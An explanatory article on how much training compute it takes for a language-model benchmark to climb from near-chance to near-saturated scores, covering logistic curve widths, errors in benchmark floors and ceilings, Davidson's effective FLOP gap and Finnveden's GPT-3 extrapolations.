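# How many orders of magnitude of training compute take a benchmark from low to near-saturated scores

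## The question and where it came from

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Developers measure the abilities of these models with benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. The score is often accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. As developers train models with more computation, accuracy on a benchmark tends to stay near the level of guessing, then climb, then flatten out near the maximum. How much extra computation does the climb take, and do different benchmarks climb at similar amounts of computation?

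These questions gained much of their importance from a forecast of the pace of AI progress. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how much harder it would be to train AI that can do all the mental work in the economy than AI that can do a fifth of it, and based part of the answer on benchmark curves.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Two of the six are used to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the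 parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Leading models take far more. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* put the largest training run of mid-2022 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 170 times as much. Ratios this large are easier to express in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs). The number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, which here is 2.2.

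More training compute first lowers a language model's cross-entropy loss. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and a certain and correct prediction gives zero. The model's loss is the average over a large body of unseen text, and lower is better.

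A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that went into training. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, over eight OOMs. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. No model can predict text perfectly, so a more general form of the law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, includes a floor:

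loss = floor + A / C^α

Here C is compute, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. According to the same text, the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another, so the law is only a local description.

The power law is also why results are plotted against the logarithm of compute. A step from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP shrinks the excess over the floor by the same proportion as a step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes 100,000 times as much compute. Equal distances on the axis should therefore represent equal ratios. A logarithmic axis also keeps the smaller runs legible. On a linear axis long enough to include Grok 4, every run below 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall in the first hundredth of the width.

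### From loss to accuracy

Accuracy cannot follow a power law over the whole range of compute, because it has a lower and an upper limit. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted curves to 130 training experiments at Apple. On two of their benchmarks, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a short passage), accuracy curved upward at low compute and began to flatten at high compute. This S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid, and the logistic curve is the standard example.

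Comparing such curves requires accounting for the different scores that guessing would earn on each benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists accuracies of 65% for PhD-level experts, 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, and 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The non-experts gained only nine of the 75 percentage points between guessing and a perfect score, even though they answered about a third of the questions correctly.

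Normalised accuracy corrects for this. With a for raw accuracy, b for the floor and c for the ceiling,

normalised accuracy = (a − b) / (c − b)

If the ceiling is 100%, the normalised scores are 0.12 for the non-experts, 0.53 for the experts and 0.95 for GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark's midpoint is the training compute at which normalised accuracy reaches 0.5. Its width is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute between normalised scores of 0.1 and 0.9. On a four-option test with a perfect answer key, normalised scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to raw scores of 32.5%, 62.5% and 92.5%.

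Both ends of the scale need a definition. If option C is right for 30% of the questions, a model can score 30% by always answering C, without any knowledge of the subject. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore sets the floor, b, at the accuracy of the best constant answer, and counts a task as solved at 90% normalised accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues instead measured the floor by training ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and averaging their scores. Where a model has to write out an answer instead of choosing one, the floor is usually close to zero.

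Getting the ceiling wrong can distort the result more. Suppose the answer key of a four-option test is wrong for one question in ten. A model that always picks the truly correct option then scores 90%, so the ceiling c should be 0.9. The midpoint between chance (25%) and this ceiling is a raw score of 57.5%, and the 90% mark is 83.5%. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would put the 90% mark at 92.5%, which even a flawless model could not reach, and would conclude that the benchmark never nears saturation. Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, and they offer a version of their law with a lower ceiling.

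### Effective compute

Newer models are better partly because they are trained with more compute, and partly because developers have found algorithms and data that achieve the same results with less compute. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying physical training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. For example, if a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and 2020 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, the run counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute relative to 2020.

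This bookkeeping assumes that one multiplier fits training runs of every size, so that better methods shift the whole curve of capability against log compute left by the same distance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that they may also make the curve steeper, and experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offer some evidence that they do. The experiments put the total gain over an older type of network at about 7.9 times for runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, around 10²² FLOP, the estimate grows to about 3,360 times. That is a long extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, the same rise in benchmark scores may span a different number of orders of magnitude in physical compute than in effective compute.

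### Davidson's question

Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and built on Bio Anchors, an earlier framework by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that could transform the economy. Davidson added a weaker system as a second milestone and asked how many times as much effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks as AI that can perform 20% of them. Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap.

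A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak, but not the turning of the wrench. Each task is weighted by the total amount people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could make the necessary changes to their software and workflows within a year and would profit from doing so. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could take AI past 5%, and by 50% the economy might already have changed beyond recognition. 20% of cognitive work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

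Davidson's best guess is a gap of about 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, though anything from about 1 to about 8 OOMs is plausible. In the central scenario, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10³² FLOP of effective compute and the 100% mark at 10³⁶, both measured in terms of 2020 algorithms. If 10³⁰ FLOP were enough for AI that can do everything, the best guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* drops to 2 or 3 OOMs, since today's systems have already covered much of the distance. If the endpoint were 10³⁸ or beyond, the best guess rises to 5 or 6. Davidson based these figures partly on the differences between benchmark curves and partly on other evidence, such as the relation of brain size to ability in animals and people, which is outside the scope of a study of benchmarks.

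The size of the gap in OOMs matters because dividing it by the yearly growth of effective compute, also in OOMs, gives the number of years between the two milestones. In Davidson's simplest calculation, 4 OOMs at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year take 8 years. A fuller simulation with the same gap, in which early AI systems speed up the research that produces later ones, shortens this to about 5 years. When Davidson let the uncertain inputs vary, the median was about 3 years.

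Recent growth has been faster than half an OOM a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from spending and 3 times from algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10 times, or one OOM a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute alone at 5 times a year, or 0.7 OOMs. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of another 10 times a year from better software, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, though this is the author's personal view and not Epoch AI's. Combining the training compute and software figures gives 1.7 OOMs a year, with a range of roughly 1.0 to 2.4 from the uncertainty in the software estimate alone.

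| Effective FLOP gap | Years at 0.5 OOMs a year | Years at 1 OOM a year | Years at 1.7 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 8 OOMs | 16 | 8 | 4.7 |

These figures come from dividing the gap by a constant growth rate, but growth may not stay constant while AI crosses the gap. Even so, the answer varies by a factor of eight across Davidson's range for the gap, more than it varies across the three growth rates.

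### Two different distances

The width of the rise on one benchmark is different from the midpoint spread, which is how far apart the midpoints of different benchmarks lie. Either can be large while the other is small, so a benchmark that took 4 OOMs to climb is not a small version of Davidson's gap.

Two hypothetical benchmarks, one on grammar and one on geometry, each have a width of only 1 OOM. Grammar has its midpoint at 10^22 FLOP and geometry at 10^26, so the midpoint spread is 4 OOMs. Models go from 10% to 90% on grammar between 10^21.5 and 10^22.5 FLOP. Neither score then changes much for three OOMs, until geometry rises from 10% to 90% between 10^25.5 and 10^26.5 FLOP.

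In the second case, both benchmarks have a width of 5 OOMs, and their midpoints are at 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both climb slowly and almost together, with a midpoint spread of only 0.3 OOMs. Someone who saw only the average of the two scores would have trouble telling how large the spread was, because the average takes between 4.5 and 5 OOMs to get from 10% to 90% in both cases. The average does level off halfway up in the first case, which would give a clue, but this plateau would disappear with fifty benchmarks whose midpoints were evenly distributed.

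Davidson's gap is more like the midpoint spread, because it depends on how much tasks differ in the effective compute they require. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains it with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising tide. If the area of the land stands for economic value and its height for the effective compute a task requires, the gap is how far the water rises between covering a fifth of the land and covering the last peak.

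Width still matters because tasks differ in how reliable AI must be before anyone can profit from using it. Davidson contrasts driving with drafting an email. Suppose that success at both tasks rises along the same logistic curve, with a width of 5 OOMs, and that a tool for drafting emails pays for itself at a success rate of 50%, while one for driving needs at least 90%. Although the midpoints are the same, driving takes at least 2.5 OOMs more compute to become worth automating.

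## What the width of a sigmoid measures

In the comparison between email and driving, both success rates followed a logistic curve with a width of 5 orders of magnitude. The width of a logistic curve depends only on its slope, which researchers can calculate from the gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in compute, a figure they often report. The width is harder to interpret. Benchmark scores can rise slowly because models master each question slowly, or because the questions range from very easy to very hard.

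### From slope to width

Let z be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that one unit of z is one OOM. The logistic curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(z − m)))

where p is normalised accuracy, m the midpoint and k the slope. At z = m the exponential equals 1, so p is one half. Solving for z gives the compute at which a model reaches any chosen accuracy:

z = m + ln(p / (1 − p)) / k

The ratio p / (1 − p) is 1/9 at an accuracy of 10% and 9 at an accuracy of 90%, so the two points are 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.39/k, OOMs apart. The climb from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4 / k, or about 2.77/k, OOMs, and the climb from 5% to 95% takes 2 ln 19 / k, or about 5.89/k. Two analysts who look at the same curve can therefore disagree by more than a factor of two about how many OOMs it takes to go from "low" to "high" scores, because they chose different cut-offs.

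The steepness at any point is dp/dz = k·p(1 − p). It is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals k/4 per OOM.

| Slope k | Steepest rise (points per OOM) | Largest gain from one full OOM (points) | 20% to 80% (OOMs) | 10% to 90% (OOMs) | 5% to 95% (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 25 | 24 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 50 | 46 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 76 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
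| 8 | 200 | 96 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The second and third columns differ because the steepest rise is a rate at a single point. When k is 4, the rate at the midpoint is 100 points per OOM, but the curve flattens on both sides, so a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by at most 76 points.

Published slopes are not always in these units. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) studies reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The paper writes the curve as 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B), where C is compute itself, not its logarithm. This is the same logistic curve, with k = B ln 10, or 2.30B. The fit for the longest run gave B = 1.70, which makes k about 3.9 and the width about 1.1 OOMs. Mistaking B for k would give 2.6 OOMs. This width is not comparable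 with one measured in total training compute, because C counts only the time spent on reinforcement learning, starting from a model that could already solve some of the problems.

### From points per OOM to width

If g is the steepest gain in normalised accuracy per OOM, then k = 4g, and the width from 10% to 90% is 4.39/(4g), or about 1.1/g.

For example, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis of released models for Epoch AI, Denain found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Guessing earns 25 points, so the 12 points are 16% of the remaining 75, which gives g = 0.16, k = 0.64 and a width of about 6.9 OOMs. Without the correction for guessing, the width would be 9.2 OOMs. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems where guessing earns almost nothing, Denain found a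 gain of about 17 points, though with much more noise, which gives a width of 6.5 OOMs. Correcting for guessing removes most of the difference between the two benchmarks' gains per OOM.

The formula needs the gain at the steepest part of the curve, but a trend line through real data usually covers flatter parts as well. A logistic curve with k = 1 rises by 25 points per OOM at its midpoint but by only 18 on average between 10% and 90%. Putting 18 points into the formula gives a width of 6.0 OOMs instead of the true 4.4. The figures of 6.9 and 6.5 may therefore be too high.

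These widths also assume that the curve is logistic. If accuracy instead rises in a straight line from floor to ceiling, the width is 0.8/g, which is 5.0 OOMs for GPQA Diamond. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted both shapes to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. Their horizontal axis was an estimated capability score, not compute, but the much sparser data on compute seem unlikely to show which shape fits better. In practice, the two shapes' widths differ less than these figures suggest, because a straight line fitted to logistic data has a gentler slope than the steepest part of the logistic curve. Other researchers use broken power laws or, like Krajewski and colleagues, a power law in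 the logarithm of accuracy, in which the upper half of the climb spans more OOMs than the lower half.

### Why a benchmark is wider than its items

A benchmark's score is an average over items, and each item has its own curve. For a single item, p is the chance that a model trained with a given amount of compute answers correctly, averaged over repeated attempts or many similar models. Suppose every item's curve is logistic with the same slope k, but the midpoints differ. How wide is the averaged curve?

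Imagine that each attempt at an item has a hidden threshold on the z axis, and that the attempt succeeds if the model's compute exceeds it. The item's curve then shows what share of the thresholds lie below each value of z. For a logistic curve, the thresholds have a variance of π²/(3k²) around the item's midpoint. If we pool the attempts on all items, the total variance is the variance between items plus the variance within them:

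variance of the benchmark's curve = Var(midpoints) + π²/(3k²)

If the slopes differ too, the second term becomes the average of π²/(3k²) over the items.

Take k = 4, so that each item takes about 1.1 OOMs to go from 10% to 90%, and let the midpoints have a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The variance within items is π²/48, or 0.21, and the variance between them is 1. The total is 1.21, which is a standard deviation of 1.10 OOMs. The width of a logistic curve is 2.42 times its standard deviation, so the benchmark takes about 2.7 OOMs. (The average of many logistic curves is not exactly logistic. If the midpoints follow a normal distribution, the exact width is 2.8.)

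In this example, 83% of the variance comes from the choice of items. Even if models went from never solving an item to always solving it at one precise amount of compute, the benchmark would still be about 2.6 OOMs wide. With the same models, adding easier and harder questions until the standard deviation of the midpoints reached 2 OOMs would increase the width to about 5, while keeping only questions of similar difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.3, would reduce it to 1.3. The width of a benchmark is thus partly a measure of how much its questions vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues interpret their slope parameter in the same way, as controlling the spread in difficulty of a benchmark's tasks.

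The overall score is not enough to separate the two sources of width. A benchmark that takes 4 OOMs might consist of near-identical items that each take 4 OOMs, or of items with sharp thresholds whose midpoints have a standard deviation of about 1.6 OOMs. Item-by-item results would distinguish these cases. Without them, the width only gives an upper limit on the spread of the item midpoints.

### Midpoints and thresholds

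Davidson asks how much compute AI needs to become good enough at each task, which may be well above the midpoint. Setting p = 0.9 in the formula for z gives a 90% threshold of m + 2.2/k. The spread of 90% thresholds therefore depends on differences in both midpoint and slope, as three hypothetical benchmarks illustrate.

| Benchmark | Slope k | 10% threshold | Midpoint | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
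| Spelling | 4 | 10^23.45 | 10^24 | 10^24.55 |
| History | 1 | 10^21.8 | 10^24 | 10^26.2 |
| Physics | 4 | 10^25.45 | 10^26 | 10^26.55 |

Spelling and history have the same midpoint, but history reaches 90% only after 1.65 OOMs more compute. History and physics have midpoints 2 OOMs apart, yet their 90% thresholds differ by only 0.35 OOMs, while their 10% thresholds differ by 3.65. Over many benchmarks the relation is

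Var(90% thresholds) = Var(m) + 4.83 Var(1/k) + 4.39 Cov(m, 1/k)

If benchmarks with later midpoints also rise more slowly, the covariance term is positive and the thresholds are more spread out than the midpoints. The thresholds can be closer together than the midpoints if the later benchmarks rise much faster, as physics does compared with history.

The choice of items also affects thresholds. In the earlier example, increasing the standard deviation of the items from 1 to 2 OOMs leaves the midpoint unchanged but raises the 90% threshold by about 1.2 OOMs.

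Stricter standards require still more compute. A logistic curve reaches 99% at m + 4.6/k and 99.9% at m + 6.9/k, so each further tenfold cut in the error rate takes about 2.3/k OOMs. With k = 1, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would take some 200 times as much compute. This assumes that the curve stays logistic very close to the ceiling, which is difficult to check because errors there are so rare.

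### Curves seen only in part

For a new benchmark, researchers often have only the lower part of the curve. Let the floor be zero and the ceiling c. Well below the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the curve is approximately

score ≈ c · exp(k(z − m))

In the early part of the curve, the ceiling c and the midpoint m affect the score only through the product c · exp(−km). Halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint earlier by 0.69/k OOMs leaves this part unchanged, so early data can determine the slope quite well but only weakly constrain where the curve will bend or level off.

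The table compares two curves. The first has a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint of 10^26 FLOP and a slope of 1. The second has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10^25.2 FLOP and a slope of 1.12.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 10²³ | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| 10²⁵ | 26.9% | 26.7% |
| 10²⁶ | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| 10²⁷ | 73.1% | 52.9% |
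| 10²⁸ | 88.1% | 57.5% |

Up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the curves differ by at most half a percentage point. On a benchmark of 198 questions, a score near 12% has a standard error of 2.3 points from chance alone. Reducing that error to half the gap between the curves at 10²⁴ FLOP would take over 15,000 questions. But by 10²⁸ FLOP, a model on one curve would answer most of the questions, while a model on the other would remain below 60%.

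If the floor and ceiling are known, ln(p / (1 − p)) is a straight line in z, so two accurate measurements are enough to find the midpoint, though this again assumes a logistic curve. If the ceiling is unknown, estimating it by computer does not solve the problem. The Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting S-shaped curves to experiments on perception, comes with a warning that data without measurements near the ceiling contain virtually no information about it.

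The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, and its score levelled off near 65%. They fitted a logistic curve and a power law that approaches a ceiling to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The power law put the ceiling at 100%, but its estimate fell to 74% when they left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours. The logistic fit gave 64.5% both times. This is good evidence for the logistic shape in that setting, although they only searched for the logistic ceiling between 45% and 80%, so that fit could not have returned 100%. The data also extended far enough for the levelling-off to affect the fit. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a logistic curve and a straight line in log compute both fit the observed range of reinforcement learning well, but their predictions diverge at higher compute because only the logistic curve has a ceiling.

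The problem is worst for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that few models score well on the newest ones, so most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve. They think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If the same happens when compute is on the horizontal axis, the estimated midpoints of the hardest benchmarks will be too high, and so will the estimated spread of midpoints.

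Results for individual items can also help. Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, invented ten AI systems of increasing size and a test of 1,000 items in two groups, one of which became easier faster than the other. A curve fitted to the average scores of the seven smallest systems kept rising almost in a straight line. A small neural network that was given each item's group detected that the easier group was nearing saturation, and correctly predicted that the average would start to rise more slowly. The paper calls the example exaggerated, and real benchmarks seldom divide so neatly. Still, the easy part of a test can be nearly saturated while the average score shows no sign of slowing.

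### Wrong floors and ceilings

A four-option test has a floor of 25%, so a raw score of 50% is only a third of the way from guessing to perfect. An analyst who ignores the floor and treats 50% as the midpoint places the midpoint 0.69/k OOMs too early. The estimated width is also about a third too large, because scores rise by only 75 points instead of 100.

Assuming too high a ceiling also makes the curve look wider than it is. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, contain errors. It also notes that incorrect answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic counterpart, to about 96%. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 96%, an analyst who assumed 100% would measure a width of 5.1/k OOMs, 16% more than the true 4.39/k. If a perfect model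 were marked wrong on every flawed MMLU question, the ceiling would be 93.5% and the apparent width 44% too large. This is probably an overestimate for MMLU, since a flawed question may still have a recognisable intended answer. The distortion grows quickly as the true ceiling falls towards the analyst's 90% mark, a raw score of 92.5%, where the apparent width becomes infinite.

Psychologists who study perception have long dealt with this problem. Their experiments might measure how often a person detects a faint image as its contrast increases. The curve has a floor from guessing, and a ceiling slightly below 100% because people sometimes blink or lose attention. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who answered 49 trials correctly at the highest contrast and then missed the fiftieth. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, that one mistake cut the fitted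 slope from 1.05 to 0.56. When they let the ceiling vary between 94% and 100%, the slope was 1.06. In their simulations, fixing the ceiling at 100% lowered slopes by up to 30%, which would make a width up to 43% too large. Collecting more trials did not reduce the bias and only made the wrong estimate look more precise. One mistake matters this much because their fitting method heavily penalizes a curve that predicts near-perfect performance where an error occurred. A least-squares fit to benchmark scores would be less sensitive.

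Letting the ceiling vary does not fully solve the problem. Prins tried to replicate the finding that it makes the estimates essentially unbiased, but found systematic bias in both thresholds and slopes, especially when the experimenter chose each new contrast based on earlier answers. Measuring near the ceiling and auditing the answer key are more useful.

*From Small to Large* (2026) audited the answer key for 612 questions from a medical benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question before judging the key, and a second reviewer was instructed to defend the published answer. The two reviewers rejected the key for 125 questions. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and hardly changed their order. On 94 of the 612 questions, every model was marked wrong and at least eight gave the same answer. The reviewers rejected the key for 59 of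 these. Such errors barely affect a ranking, but they lower the top of the curve, where the 90% threshold lies. They can also affect several benchmarks at once, because later benchmarks copy mistaken labels from earlier ones, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found.

Subtracting the error rate from 100% nevertheless doesn't give a hard limit on scores. About 10.5% of the labels are wrong in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents for testing software that sorts them by type. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a model can still score 98.8% because it reproduces most of the wrong labels. If the ceiling were set at 89.5%, that model's normalised accuracy would exceed 1.

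## Extrapolations from the GPT-3 model series

In 2020 OpenAI published scores on dozens of benchmarks for GPT-3, a series of eight language models that differ mainly in size. Later that year, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used these scores to estimate how much more compute a model would need to reach near-perfect accuracy. Even the largest GPT-3 model was well short of the ceiling on most of the tests, so Finnveden had to assume the shape of each curve to extend it to higher scores. Two follow-ups compared the forecast with newer models, and Davidson drew on the graphs when estimating the effective FLOP gap.

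### From benchmark scores to compute

The GPT-3 models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens, so training compute ranges from about 2 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over 3 orders of magnitude. The forecast relies on few-shot scores, meaning that the prompt includes a few solved examples before each new question and the model gets no extra training for the task.

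The benchmarks fall into 11 categories: translation, factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, completing a passage, Winograd questions (which ask who or what a pronoun refers to), SAT analogies, SuperGLUE (a suite of eight language tests), arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI. In ANLI, the model judges whether a statement fits a description, and people wrote the questions to fool earlier language models.

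Finnveden normalised the scores in each category, using the score from random answers or from always giving the most common answer as the floor. The ceiling took more guesswork. Finnveden set it about 5% above human scores where those were available. For translation, Finnveden used 55 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. The overall average gives each category equal weight. An average over individual benchmarks turns sharply upward at the largest model because arithmetic has ten benchmarks, while the average category has about 4.5. Most of that upturn disappears when arithmetic counts only once.

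Plotting scores against model size would have given a misleading slope, because all eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the scaling laws of the time, that was far more than the small models needed and barely enough for the largest, so the small models were unusually good for their size. A line through all eight would start too high and rise too slowly, underestimating the gain from increasing size and data together.

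Finnveden plotted accuracy against the logarithm of each model's cross-entropy loss instead. If loss follows a power law in compute, log loss is linear in log compute, so a logistic curve in one is a stretched logistic curve in the other. The method assumes that loss predicts benchmark scores well regardless of how a model reached that loss. For example, a small model trained on a lot of text should score as well as a large model trained on less text if both have the same loss.

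The last step was to convert loss into compute, using one of two scaling laws from Kaplan and colleagues that give different results. One relates loss directly to compute, assuming the developer chooses model size and training time well. The other relates loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data, for models trained until they stop improving. Beyond about a trillion parameters, the first law predicts less compute than processing the necessary data once would take. Finnveden therefore used the second law and estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Under this law, the most efficient amount of data grows as the 0.74 power of model size, so a model with ten times the parameters needs 5.5 times the data and 55 times the compute.

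This conversion left the starting point somewhat uncertain. OpenAI had spent about six times as much compute on GPT-3 as the curve implied for a model with its loss, a difference of 0.8 OOMs. A second set of constants from Kaplan and colleagues raised the final compute estimates by another factor of two to five.

### The 2020 forecast

Most categories improved at similar rates and looked roughly linear over the observed range. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and sigmoids with a midpoint at 50%. He left ANLI, arithmetic and unscrambling out of the linear fits because they clearly did not follow a line. The smaller models made almost no progress on them, and scores then rose abruptly on arithmetic and unscrambling but barely began to rise on ANLI. He left only ANLI out of the sigmoid fits. All three categories still counted towards the average.

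The linear and sigmoid fits are similar over the observed data but diverge near the maximum score. Finnveden expected the linear fits to be too optimistic above 90%, because progress should slow near the ceiling, and preferred the sigmoids as a median guess. But the data looked so linear that the sigmoids seemed more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it.

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal performance was at least 3 OOMs of compute away, and more likely 5 to 6. Starting from the compute actually used to train GPT-3, this means at least 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and more likely 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹. At 2020 prices, 3 OOMs more compute would have cost about $1 billion, and 5 to 6 OOMs more would have cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Finnveden thought that better software might reduce the requirement by about one OOM, after accounting for possible bottlenecks such as a shortage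 of data.

### How the Chinchilla law shortened the axis

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a new scaling law along with a model called Chinchilla. They found that developers should increase data in proportion to model size, instead of as its 0.74 power. The part of the loss that training can remove is, by their fit,

reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A developer who follows the older rule makes the model too large and gives it too little data. The first term becomes small while the second dominates, and moving compute from parameters to data would lower the total.

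For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.312. The best split between parameters and data reaches the same loss with about a third of the compute. The saving grows with scale. Suppose a developer starts from GPT-3 and enlarges it by the older rule, until training takes 10²⁷ FLOP. A model with the better split would match the result at about 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the compute. Because the saving is larger at the far end of the axis than at the near end, every distance between the two shrinks:

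| Distance from GPT-3 under the older rule | Distance to the same loss under the Chinchilla law |
|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2.6 OOMs |
| 5 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs |
| 6 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs |

The benchmark scores are the same on both axes, so a sigmoid that spans 6 OOMs on the old axis spans about 5 on the new one. By this calculation, changing the scaling law alone would have reduced the central forecast from 5–6 OOMs to roughly 4–5.

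A reader of *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), the first follow-up, suggested a much larger correction. The reader extended lines on graphs from the Chinchilla paper and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. Finnveden doubted this, because the 2020 forecast had already assumed that data would have to grow faster in future than those lines implied. The old losses also couldn't be used directly in the new law, because the two groups had measured loss on different text and tokenized it differently, and the Chinchilla law includes a floor of 1.69 that the older one lacks.

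In 2023 Finnveden converted each GPT-3 model's reported loss by finding the parameter count and amount of data that would reach it with the least compute under the older scaling law, then putting those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula. Using the actual 300 billion tokens would have been simpler, but OpenAI had probably not tuned the small models well enough to benefit from so much text. The two methods differ by a factor of about four in compute for the smallest models and 1.6 for the largest.

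### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google's 2022 model PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Training used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.9 OOMs more than GPT-3. Google did not report a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred PaLM's position on the loss axis from its parameter count and amount of training data. PaLM's average score was right on the trend fitted to GPT-3 alone, though some individual categories scored above their predicted values and others below.

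PaLM-2 followed in 2023, but its training compute was less certain. Google's report, quoted by Willison (2023), describes the largest version as "significantly smaller" than PaLM but trained with more compute. According to a press leak, it had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finnveden considered a range of 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Chinchilla-equivalent compute plausible, and the average trend fell within that range. Google reported PaLM-2's scores with one solved example in the prompt instead of several, so this comparison also used GPT-3's one-example scores.

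Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, each in a different category.

| Category | PaLM | PaLM-2 | GPT-4 (one benchmark each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | above trend | above trend | no score |
| Common sense | on trend | on trend | ARC-Challenge: above |
| Reading comprehension | on trend | on trend | DROP: below |
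| Completing a passage | below trend | below trend | HellaSwag: on trend |
| Winograd questions | below trend | below trend | WinoGrande: below |
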